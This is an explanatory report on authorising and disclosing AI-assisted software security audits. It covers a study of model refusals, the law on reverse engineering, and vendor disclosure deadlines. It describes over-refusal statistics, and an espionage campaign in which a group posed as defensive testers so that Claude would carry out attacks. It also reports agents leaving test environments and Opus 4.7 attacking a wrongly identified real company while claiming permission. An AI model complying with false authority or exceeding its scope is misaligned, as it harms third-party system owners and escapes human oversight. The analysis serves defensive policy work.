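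The researchers propose two explanations for the effect of stated authority. A justification may signal that the request is sensitive, since people rarely mention having permission for routine tasks such as formatting a spreadsheet. Or the models may have learned to associate phrases such as "I'm a security researcher" with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be correct.

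To test the effect directly, the researchers had the signs of authorisation removed from the prompts that contained them, while keeping the technical request. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison between different students' prompts. But a model's answers vary between runs, so some of the refused requests would probably have succeeded on a second try with the same wording. The paper doesn't report rerunning the original prompts to check this.

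The only rewritten prompt printed in the paper also shows how hard it is to change just one thing. In the original, a student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a team for a competition. The rewrite still mentioned a cybersecurity challenge and changed only part of the stated purpose. Llama refused the original but answered the rewrite. An intruder could use the same program, so this refusal is less clearly a mistake than most of the others.

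### How far to trust the numbers

The weakest part of the study is how it counts refusals. A program searched each answer for set phrases and recorded a refusal if it found one. One of these phrases is "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and found refusals in 35%, whereas the program had found them in 50%. The program and the readers agreed on 80% of the answers, which implies that about 35 of the 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals.

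The researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds and that the patterns still hold. The overall direction probably does hold, but the errors may be more common in answers about attacks, where words like "malicious" and "dangerous" are part of the subject. That would exaggerate both the differences between tasks and the factor of 2.72.

The labels on the prompts are crude too. "Dump" counts as offensive vocabulary, although people also dump databases to back them up. "Defender" counts as a sign of authorisation, although Microsoft's antivirus software is also called Defender. The paper describes the requests with and without offensive words as equivalent in meaning, but the researchers did not match them in pairs, so the requests with offensive words may have asked for riskier things.

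The 50% refusal rate deserves the least weight. The published rates imply that only about ten prompts contained both offensive vocabulary and a sign of authorisation, so that rate represents roughly five refusals.

The researchers also trained a program to predict refusals. When it used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, it scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it used only the offensive words and the signs of authorisation, it scored 0.572. The researchers infer that models respond more to a request's overall resemblance to harmful requests than to particular words. That is plausible, but the second score would be low even if models did respond to particular words, because only about one prompt in twenty contained an offensive word and signs of authorisation were almost as rare.

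The study has two other limits that matter for policy. The models it tested date from 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their safeguards several times since. It also has no malicious prompts for comparison, so it can show that mentioning their authority left honest defenders worse off, but not whether distrusting such statements also stopped any attackers.

### An intruder who claimed to be a tester

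Trusting a claim of authorisation did great harm in at least one case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company's threat intelligence team detected and stopped. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in its summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, that a Chinese state-sponsored group posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests and convinced Claude. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work on its own. The group targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

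The claim was false on all three counts: the security firm was a pretence, the targets had agreed to nothing, and so there was no agreed scope. An identity check would have tested only the first, and a state could probably set up a front company that would pass it. Evidence of authority would have been much harder to fake, because the group would have needed some 30 unrelated organisations to confirm that they had hired it. A provider that required a phone call to each target would very likely have stopped the operation at the start.

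The case shows that a skilled, state-backed group found the claim worth making, but a single case isn't enough to tell how often intruders use this trick or whether Claude would have refused without it.

### How much the sentence should count

The espionage case makes the models' suspicion in the Scale AI study look less foolish. How far a statement should change a model's estimate of the user depends on who tends to make it:

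odds of an honest user after the claim = odds before × (share of honest users who make the claim ÷ share of intruders who make it)

The published rates imply that about 6% of the students' prompts contained a sign of authorisation. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who send a certain request are honest, that honest people claim authorisation 6% of the time, and that intruders claim it in 60% of their attempts. A claim of authorisation then raises the chance that the user is an intruder from 1% to about 9%. If intruders made the claim in only 6% of their attempts, the chance would stay at 1%.

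The 60% figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real share. Professional testers may also mention their contracts more often than students in a competition. The calculation still shows that a true statement can count against the person who makes it, because honest people seldom think to make it.

But building this into a model as a rule would be a bad idea. Honest users would learn to leave out context that helps the model give a better answer, and intruders would drop the phrase once they noticed it hurt them. A better rule would give the claim alone almost no weight in either direction and rely on evidence that someone can check. If 20% of honest testers could supply a confirmed statement of work and only one intruder in a thousand could, the same formula would multiply the odds by 200.

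### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, tells models to assume good intentions when a request is unclear and nothing else forbids it (OpenAI, 2025). It also says that models should not ask users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. This makes sense for security work, because an intruder would lie. If a user openly states an illicit aim, however, the model should refuse even information that it would otherwise provide.

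In one of OpenAI's examples, a shopkeeper asks which methods shoplifters use. The model should list the common ones without detailed instructions, although a thief could send the same message. OpenAI acknowledges that this is not ideal and treats the thief's request as misuse by a person, which it can address by acting against the account.

The document similarly said that a model asked to translate, summarise or analyse sensitive text should assume that the user has the right to share it, because OpenAI's terms forbid violating other people's rights and the model often lacks the context to judge. OpenAI did not write this rule for source code, but the same reasoning would lead a model to assume that a thief had the right to share a stolen repository.

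The rules for actions were stricter. OpenAI listed hacking among the high-risk activities that a model may not undertake unless its instructions explicitly authorise them. Those instructions come from the user or the product's developer, who might not own the target. The rule therefore forbids an AI agent from hacking on its own initiative, but a user who falsely claims permission can satisfy its wording. The target's owner then has to rely on separate rules against helping with illicit behaviour, which a model can apply only if it notices that something is wrong.

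The Spec is more useful for an honest auditor who wants the AI to stay within limits. Before a long task, the user and model should agree which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Only the original user or developer can widen that scope, and any agent the model delegates work to must also keep to it. Quoted text, attached files and tool output carry no authority by default. If an agent finds a server file that authorises tests of the whole network, it should treat the file as information and stay within its existing scope. The same applies to a permission letter the user attaches, unless the user's own message tells the model to follow it.

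OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it argues that models which take more consequential actions need good judgement where their instructions do not cover the situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. He also points out a new rule against getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

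Models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when someone describes the task as a simulation, unless their instructions explicitly say otherwise. Because of this exception, a developer who explicitly but wrongly states that nothing in a test is real could remove the protection.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section of the Model Spec on how a model should use context from earlier conversations, files and tools. Under it, the model should keep what the user said apart from what it has inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays invoices checks with the user before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed.

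For security tests, this would mean that permission for last month's test does not cover this month's. Asking the user would also be appropriate here, because the question is which action the user wants, rather than whether the user is honest. Still, Cornelißen notes that OpenAI itself admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic's counterpart is a document it calls Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI sets out principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. When Claude cannot verify a claim, Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgement of the whole situation. This could help with an odd but honest request that no rule covers. It also makes the result harder for a tester to predict, and good judgement depends on the model considering permission at all.

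Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident suggest that this is the weak point, although the model always stopped claiming permission when asked who had granted it. An audit harness could put that question to the model before any step that touches a running system, and stop the audit unless the answer names a person.

### A payment service with three owners

Suppose a firm wants an AI security audit of its payment service. The firm wrote the service's code and keeps it private, but the service includes a library for reading card data that the firm licenses from another company. A test copy runs on a server that a supplier operates. Although the firm sees the service as one product, authorisation has to be considered separately for the firm's code, the library and the server because each has a different owner.

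Whoever runs the audit first has to show who they are. For an employee, a company account and a record from the employer are enough. An outside consultant needs a statement of work that names them, confirmed by someone at the firm. Each part of the service then needs evidence of its own:

- **The firm's own code.** The firm shows that it controls the original repository, and a manager responsible for the service approves the audit in writing. The approval names the repository and version, and specifies whether the AI may only report flaws or may also build and run exploits on an isolated copy.
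- **The licensed library.** The firm needs the licence agreement and, if that does not clearly allow security testing, written consent from the library's owner. The consent should state whether the AI may examine the compiled program and who will receive any findings. What a licence can forbid is partly a matter of law.
- **The supplier's test server.** The firm needs written permission from someone at the supplier who can give it. It should list the exact addresses, the start and end times, the permitted methods and a person who can stop the test. If the supplier rents the machine from a cloud company, the test also has to follow that company's rules.

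The usual evidence is misleading for two of these parts. The library's files may sit in a folder inside the firm's repository, so a check of who controls the repository would make the library look like the firm's property. The test server may have an address under the firm's domain, so the firm would pass a domain check for a machine it does not own. A person who knows the contracts has to draw these boundaries, because the AI can't reliably infer them from the files.

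The test server may also connect to systems outside the three parts, such as a bank's test network for card payments. The supplier can't give permission for those. Unless the bank agrees separately, the firm should replace the connection with a dummy that returns made-up answers. It should also check that the server holds no real card numbers, since the supplier's permission does not cover the cardholders' privacy.

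The firm can start on its own code as soon as the manager approves, without waiting for the other permissions. While the library's owner considers the request, the AI can examine how the firm's code calls the library and whether that code checks the data that comes back. If the supplier refuses, the firm can run a copy of the service on its own isolated machine. It would learn less about the supplier's firewall and settings, but it could still confirm most flaws in its own code.

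The scope belongs in the harness developer's instructions, which outrank anything the AI reads later in a file or on a server. The instructions should name the person who approved each part, exclude the library's folder until consent arrives and give the test server's exact address. The contracts can stay with the firm's lawyers, because the AI can't verify a signature and doesn't need to read the prices. The harness should also enforce the time limit. If the supplier's permission ends at midnight on Friday, the harness should cut the connection then, even if the AI hasn't finished.

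## What the law accepts as permission to examine software

The firm with the payment service needed consent from three owners, partly because some of the service ran on someone else's server. Customers who only want to study a program on their own computers can often do so without asking the vendor. Testing another company's live server without permission is a crime in most countries.

Several bodies of law determine whether a software audit is permitted. Hacking statutes protect computers, copyright restricts the copying of programs, and licences and confidentiality agreements bind the people who accept them. An audit can comply with one and break another. Legislators wrote most of these rules long before AI could audit software, so how they apply to AI audits is often a matter of interpretation.

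### The US hacking statute

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act covers any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue.

The CFAA criminalises unauthorised access to computers, so it has little bearing on an audit that stays on the auditor's own machine. A consultant who reads a copy of a client's repository and a customer who reverse-engineers a program on their own laptop are not entering anyone else's system. The CFAA becomes relevant when a test reaches a server that someone else runs.

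Courts long disagreed about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covered people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the act. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to him, such as files or databases. Justice Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. Van Buren had access to the database, so his improper motive did not make the search a violation.

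The Court did not decide whether a contract or a written policy counts as a gate, or only a technical barrier does. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* adds that the Court did not explain how a wrongdoer must get around the gate. An analysis in Lawfare points to a footnote suggesting that the test may rest on authentication, such as a password.

The online shop's invoice flaw falls into this gap. The page asks visitors to log in but sends any invoice to any customer. A defence lawyer would argue that the site left access open, and a prosecutor that other customers' invoices were obviously off-limits. In a similar case in 2010, Andrew Auernheimer and an associate collected about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T with a script that changed an identification number in a web address. A jury convicted Auernheimer, but in 2014 an appeals court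 threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, without deciding whether the access was authorised.

### The Justice Department's policy on research

Since May 2022, the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual has directed federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

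The department also won't charge someone with exceeding authorised access just for breaking a website's terms of service. For that charge, code or configuration must divide the computer into areas, although the barrier doesn't have to be a good one. The department's example of a case it might bring is one against a person who has an account on a web service and gets into someone else's.

That is close to the case of a stranger who tries the shop's invoice numbers one after another. A tester who opens two accounts and views one account's invoice from the other faces much less legal risk, because she sees only her own data. The shop's terms may forbid second accounts, but under the policy that breach alone would not lead to a charge.

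The policy also requires that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. This matters for AI agents, several of which left their test environments and broke into strangers' systems in 2026. An operator who did not know this was happening would probably not face a federal charge. He could not claim ignorance if he had read the logs and let the agent continue, or if he had received a clear cease-and-desist letter. He would also struggle to show that he had designed the test to avoid harm if he had given the agent an open internet connection and no written scope.

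*Policy Pulse* points out that researchers can't enforce the policy in court and that it does not bind judges, states or private parties who sue. The policy therefore reduces the risk of federal prosecution much more than the risk of a lawsuit from a vendor.

### Copyright and digital locks

For closed-source products, the more important US rule is often section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption around a program. Unlike the CFAA, it can apply to a device the auditor owns. It doesn't apply to programs without such protection.

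Congress included a permanent exception for security testing (reproduced on Digital Law Online), but the tester needs authorisation from the computer's owner or operator and must not break other laws, including the CFAA. Researchers rely more on a temporary exemption, which the Librarian of Congress can renew every three years.

The current text, in the Federal Register (2024), lets a researcher bypass the protection on a lawfully acquired device, or on any computer or network whose owner or operator agrees. Neither case requires the software vendor's consent, so a company could let a consultant bypass the encryption on a database program on the company's own server.

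The researcher must examine the software only for security research, and in an environment designed to avoid harm. The researcher must use the results mainly to make the class of device it runs on, or the users of those devices, safer, and may not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. The exemption is not a defence under any other law.

These conditions do not depend on the researcher's tools, so someone who uses AI to get past a lock and analyse the code should qualify in the same way as someone who does it by hand. Companies that sell such tools face more legal risk, because the Librarian can exempt the act of bypassing a lock but not the separate offence of supplying products or services designed mainly for that purpose. Selling a general-purpose model is probably legal because the model has many other uses, but selling an agent specifically for stripping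 the protection from software might not be.

In 2024, the Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The proposal was about studying AI models themselves, so the refusal doesn't stop anyone from using AI to examine ordinary software under the existing exemption.

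The research exemption is very likely to be renewed at its next review. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Renewal would extend the research exemption from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office is also considering ten classes of proposals, nearly all for new or broader exemptions, with first comments due on 7 December 2026 and final replies due on 22 March 2027.

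Two petitions from August argue that researchers still need the protection. Blaze and Bellovin, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, write that one of them had faced threats of litigation in the past three years over his work on voting software. They also say they know of software makers that had threatened journalists for reporting on security research. Specter, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, cites a 2026 study of researchers' legal risks by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas as evidence that many still receive legal threats. The petitioners want the exemption renewed and don't count the threats, so it is hard to tell how common such threats are. But a threat can stop a project even if the vendor would lose in court, because few academics can afford to fight the case.

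### Licences that forbid reverse engineering

Taking a program apart usually involves copying it, which may infringe copyright even where there is no lock to bypass. US courts have been fairly generous about such copying. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court held that a games company could copy and disassemble Sega's programs to learn how to make compatible games, because it had no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. A security researcher has a good argument for the same treatment.

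The argument that copyright law permits reverse engineering is much weaker for someone who has agreed not to do it. Many software licences forbid customers to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the product. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit appeals court enforced such a term, although copyright law might have allowed the copying. The Eighth Circuit did the same in *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), against programmers who had built a free alternative to Blizzard's online gaming service. In an older case, *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the court refused to enforce a ban, but that case concerned an unusual Louisiana statute. A US auditor should therefore expect a court to enforce the ban.

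Breaking a licence is normally a civil matter. A vendor would have trouble proving much financial loss from a researcher who reported a flaw privately and helped to fix it. The vendor could still cancel the licence, which may be worse than paying damages for a business that runs on the product.

In 2015 Mary Ann Davidson, then Oracle's chief security officer, told customers in a blog post to stop reverse engineering Oracle's products because their licences forbade it. Oracle quickly removed the post and said that it did not reflect the company's beliefs. Customers should therefore ask for written consent even from a friendly vendor, because its security team's position may differ from the licence terms.

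### Decompilation in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's Software Directive of 2009, a person with the right to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it normally. They may also decompile it (turn the compiled program back into something like source code) to make other software work with it. Any contract term that removes these rights is void.

A dispute between SAS and World Programming shows how far EU and US law differ. World Programming, a British company, bought a licence for SAS's statistics software, studied how it behaved and wrote a competing product. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a licensee may study software this way even for purposes outside the licence. SAS sued over the same conduct in the United States and won on breach of licence and fraud. The jury's award came to $79 million after trebling, and an appeals court upheld the result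 in 2017. That court read the licence's ban on reverse engineering as covering more than decompilation, so an audit in which an AI only observes how a program responds could also breach such a ban.

In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the Court of Justice extended customers' rights by holding that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, as far as the correction requires. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office, had decompiled part of a Top System program to switch off a function that was causing problems. The vendor and customer may agree on how errors will be corrected, for instance by making the vendor responsible, but their contract can't rule out correction altogether.

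It is uncertain whether the ruling covers a security audit. The Court described an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction. A missing permission check is an error in the everyday sense, but a program with that flaw may work perfectly until someone attacks it. Selor also knew what was wrong before it decompiled the program, whereas an AI audit decompiles the whole program to find out whether anything is wrong. The case for coverage is strongest when an audit starts from a specific suspicion and weakest when a researcher scans hundreds of products with no plan to repair any of them.

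An auditor in the EU can reduce the risk by first testing how the program behaves, which the licence can't forbid, and then decompiling only the part that seems to contain a flaw. This is slower than giving an AI the entire program.

British law started from the same European rules and still protects the right to observe, study and test software. It protects error correction less, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets a contract prohibit it. The Court of Justice decided *Top System* after the UK's transition out of the EU ended, so British courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

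### Protection for researchers in other countries

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime whatever the motive, with no defence for security research. CyberUp, a campaign to reform the act, argues that Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta, Portugal and the United States already protect cyber professionals, *Policy Pulse* reports. The protections on that list differ a great deal. The table compares three of them with the position in the UK:

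| Country | Form of protection | Main conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Statute, since 2023 | No intent to harm; nothing beyond what the test needs; prompt reports to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre; no publication without the centre's consent |
| Portugal | Statute, adopted in December 2025 | Prompt report; no profit beyond normal pay; no malware, phishing or denial of service; deletion of data soon after the repair |
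| United States | Instructions to federal prosecutors, since 2022 | No effect on private lawsuits or state law |
| United Kingdom | None yet; the government has promised a defence | Reported draft covers only scanning, by a small group of accredited professionals |

Belgian and Portuguese researchers can rely on their country's statute in court, but Americans can't rely on the Justice Department's policy there. In exchange, the Belgian and Portuguese researchers accept duties that the US policy does not impose, such as reporting to a government agency.

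The British draft would protect only about 300 of the country's 69,600 cyber professionals, according to an analysis summarised in *Policy Pulse*, because it applies only to UK nationals with a chartered title from the UK Cyber Security Council. It would leave out independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and work by AI agents. *Policy Pulse* later reported that in July 2026 ministers told the House of Lords the defence belonged in a National Security Bill, which they had not yet published, so the terms could still change.

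Excluding AI agents from the defence would be a mistake if a chartered tester lost its protection by using one. The harm from a test depends on what it does to the target, and a careless person with a conventional scanner can cause a lot of it. Requiring a named person to supervise the agent and answer for its actions would address most of the concern about agents.

### Showing the code to an AI company

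An auditor with the right to read a program may still lack the right to send it to an AI provider. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so every file the harness submits leaves the client's control.

Whether a consultant may share a client's code with an AI provider depends mainly on their contract. Confidentiality agreements commonly forbid disclosure to third parties without consent. Some make an exception for subcontractors who accept the same duties, but the provider's standard terms may not meet the client's requirements. An employee has to follow the employer's rules. Using a company account with an approved provider is usually enough, but pasting the same code into a personal account may be grounds for dismissal. Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools on company devices in 2023, after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT.

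Trade-secret law adds a further risk, because in the US and the EU it protects information only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the right to it. A business agreement that requires the AI provider to keep the code confidential and not to train models on it should avoid this result. Sharing the code through a consumer account whose conversations the provider may use for training is much harder to defend as consistent with reasonable steps.

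Sending out code is riskier for a consultant than for the owner, who risks its own secret. A consultant who does so without consent discloses the client's secret, and the client could sue for misappropriation as well as breach of contract.

Verified access can make the conflict worse, because it usually comes with data retention. A bank might insist that no outside company store its code, which would stop its consultant from using the models that can validate the flaws. The consultant needs to raise this before signing, because the bank may not expect it.

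A good audit contract names the AI provider and specifies how long the provider may keep the code, whether it may train on that code, and which files the consultant must not send. The consultant should never send passwords or customer records. The contract should also state who may be told about the findings. Otherwise, the client's confidentiality terms could prevent a consultant who discovers a flaw in an open-source library from warning the library's maintainers.

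Running an open-weight model on the client's own machines avoids sending the code to an outside company. Andrew Ng's team finished its review with open-weight models because others had refused, but confidentiality is an equally good reason to use them. If the auditor rents the same model from a hosting company, however, the code goes to that company.

### Permission published in advance

A disclosure policy or bounty programme gives permission in advance to anyone who follows its rules. This permission is more than a promise not to sue, because access authorised by the owner is not an offence under the CFAA. For that reason, the U.S. Department of Justice advised organisations in an earlier framework that clearly describing the authorised conduct would make a violation substantially less likely.

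In July 2026, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and cybersecurity agencies from the UK, the Netherlands and Japan published joint advice on how to write these rules, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). Its sample safe-harbour wording covers researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The supplier promises that it "will consider your research to be authorized", will work with the researcher to resolve the problem, and will not recommend or pursue legal action. If a third party sues the researcher, the supplier promises to make its authorisation known.

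The last promise is the most limited. If the shop's site runs on a hosting company's machines, the shop can tell a court that it agreed to the test, but it can't consent for the host. The sample also leaves out licence terms. A supplier that promises not to take legal action over the research could hardly sue a researcher for reverse engineering its product, but stating that the policy overrides the licence would be simpler. As *Policy Pulse* noted, none of this changes any statute.

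CISA and its partners want suppliers to set the widest possible scope, because attackers ignore lists of permitted addresses. They also recommend that suppliers consider accepting anonymous reports. But under the AI companies' access programmes, a researcher who reports under a pseudonym may be unable to get the best model for the job, even with the owner's full permission to test the product.

### Whether the permission covers AI testing

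The joint advice does not mention AI or automated testing. A Cloud Security Alliance paper, summarised in the June issue of *Policy Pulse*, found that existing safe harbours do not explicitly cover research that AI assists or carries out by itself.

Safe harbours rarely list the tools a researcher may use, but this doesn't mean that unlisted tools, such as debuggers, are forbidden. If a person uses AI to study a product and then tests one suspected flaw by hand, ordinary safe-harbour wording should cover the work. However, some programmes ban automated scanners, and a researcher would be unwise to assume that such a ban doesn't cover AI agents.

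Agents are more likely to break the other rules. CISA suggests prohibiting activities such as repeatedly accessing a system, guessing passwords by brute force, and copying, editing or deleting data, all of which an agent can do in a few minutes. On the shop's site, seeing one wrong invoice would be enough for a report, but an agent told to "prove the impact" might download thousands. CISA also wants researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it, so the harness should stop at the first confirmation.

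A very wide scope also creates a risk that an agent will attack systems the owner does not control. A person can usually tell whether a server belongs to the company that published the policy, but an agent may not. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. A researcher who uses an agent should therefore turn the owner's broad permission into a short list of addresses, even though the owner did not ask for one.

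If an agent exceeds what the policy permits, protection under the sample wording depends on whether the researcher made a good-faith effort to comply. A researcher who limited the agent's network access and watched its actions would have a reasonable claim to protection, but one who only pasted the policy into a prompt and left the agent unsupervised would not. Suppliers could remove much of the doubt by saying that they welcome AI tools, that the person running them is responsible, and how many requests a minute the site can handle.

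### The AI companies' own research

Anthropic and OpenAI look for flaws in other people's software under different published rules. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software where the company has "obtained appropriate authorization" for the research. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers open-source and commercial software with no such condition. It includes flaws that AI agents find and products that OpenAI uses in its own operations.

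OpenAI's document covers how to report flaws once someone has found them. It does not rule out some research that Anthropic's rule would exclude, such as decompiling a video-conferencing program that OpenAI had bought and telling the vendor what it found. But the wording does not prove that OpenAI examines commercial products without permission, and a licence could still forbid such research.

OpenAI's approach is closer to established practice. Google's Project Zero has reported flaws in Microsoft's and Apple's products for years, whether or not the vendors wanted it to, and many of those flaws would have gone unfixed if it had needed their permission. Vendors with the worst security also have the most reason to refuse permission. If every AI company followed Anthropic's rule, criminals would be using open-weight models to examine products that defenders had never been able to check with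 the best tools.

Anthropic has reason to be more careful than a single researcher. Its systems can search thousands of programs, so a legal mistake would be repeated thousands of times, and its most capable models have attacked the wrong targets before. This is a good argument for requiring permission before any test of a live service, but a much weaker one when Anthropic has lawfully bought a program and runs it on an isolated machine, where nobody else's system is at risk.

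Customers face a similar restriction. Anthropic's usage policy lets people test systems they own or operate. A business that wants to check its accounting package operates the computer but does not own the program, and the policy is unclear about whether that is enough. Anthropic's ordinary filters also block searches for flaws in compiled programs. A European company could therefore have a legal right to study the package but still need verified access or a different model to do so.

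## Three views on how AI-found flaws should be disclosed

Having the right to study a program leaves open what to do about its flaws. If the online shop's audit finds the memory error in the photo library, the shop has to tell the library's maintainers, and someone has to decide when to make the error public.

Anthropic and Google set the date for publishing a flaw in advance. OpenAI and Red Hat leave most of the timing to the people who make and distribute the fix. Some open-source maintainers now doubt that keeping a flaw secret helps much, because other people's AI systems can find it too.

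### Fixed deadlines

Until the end of 2026, Anthropic gives vendors and maintainers 90 days to deal with a flaw it reports. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out, if that happens sooner. Several rules can change the date:

- A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.
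- If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within 7 days. It may allow another 7 if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time.
- If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator, and the deadline still applies. It used to wait 30 days before doing this.
- If a repair is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard, Anthropic works out a separate timetable with the vendor.

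Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the update. The wait used to be 45 days. If the photo library's maintainers released a patch on day 20, the flaw would become public that day and the full details would follow on day 50.

A researcher at Anthropic normally confirms each finding before the company reports it. Anthropic labels the report as AI-generated research, includes a candidate patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace before sending many findings to one project. If a maintainer disagrees about a flaw's severity, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating. A maintainer could therefore gain 15 days by rating a serious flaw as moderate, though that is a small benefit for misleading their own users.

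Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the old norms assumed that repairs move at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. It says neither assumption still holds, because models can help write fixes and the company sees more and more rediscovery. But the announcement also gives a reason to doubt that repairs have sped up much. Some high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic reported more than 90 days ago are still not public, although they are past the current deadline, which Anthropic has evidently not always enforced. Their maintainers are getting 30 more days.

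Google's Project Zero announced a change to its policy three days earlier, on 13 November. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and Project Zero published the details of the flaw 30 days after the patch. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a single period that starts on the day Project Zero reports the flaw and ends when it publishes the details, whether or not a fix exists. The period is 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028.

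The immediate effect is limited, and fast vendors actually get more time before disclosure. A flaw patched on day 47 used to become public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 on day 113. Both now become public on day 90. The later steps will put more pressure on vendors. By 2028, a vendor that patches on day 20 will have ten days to get the update to its users before the flaw becomes public.

Google has also abolished the 14-day grace period. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. It still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are using or that are already public, and for vendors that ask for early publication. It may also give more time in rare cases such as the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

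| | Anthropic | Google's Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in December 2026 | 90 days | 90 days | None |
| Later deadlines | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest, from January 2027 | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | None |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, with 7 more on request | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| Extra time | 14 days on request; separate timetable for hard cases | Rare exceptions | Open-ended |
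| Full details after a patch | 30 days later | On the original date | Usually when the vendor agrees |

Google ignores severity because it affects how badly a flaw would hurt users, but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but a vendor with fifty reports and two engineers still has to decide which to fix first. Vendors told Google that a harsh deadline could push its reports ahead of more serious ones, and that companies that couldn't meet it might stop trying, so Google is shortening the period in stages. Anthropic gave less than seven weeks' notice of a cut to 30 days, although many of its reports go to open-source projects, which often have fewer people to spare.

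### Timing led by the people who make the repair

OpenAI does not commit to strict publication dates. After a security engineer has reviewed the report of a flaw, OpenAI sends it privately to the vendor or maintainer, and usually publishes only with their explicit consent. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says the company expects its models to find more bugs and more complicated ones, which may need closer collaboration and more time to fix properly.

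The exceptions are broad. OpenAI may publish without consent if it has credible evidence of attacks, if it cannot reach the vendor, or if the vendor seems unlikely to act or has not acted diligently. It may also publish if the law requires it, or if doing so is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It can also pass a report to bodies such as CISA without the vendor's agreement.

Almost any badly handled report would fit one of these exceptions, so OpenAI keeps most of the power that a deadline gives, but the vendor doesn't know when OpenAI would use it. Setting no deadline is kinder to a volunteer who is doing their best, but it leaves a security team without a date to show its managers, and having that date very likely made Project Zero's deadlines work. OpenAI set out its reasons in June 2025, before the flood of reports in 2026, and said it expected the policy to change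 substantially as security testing became more automated.

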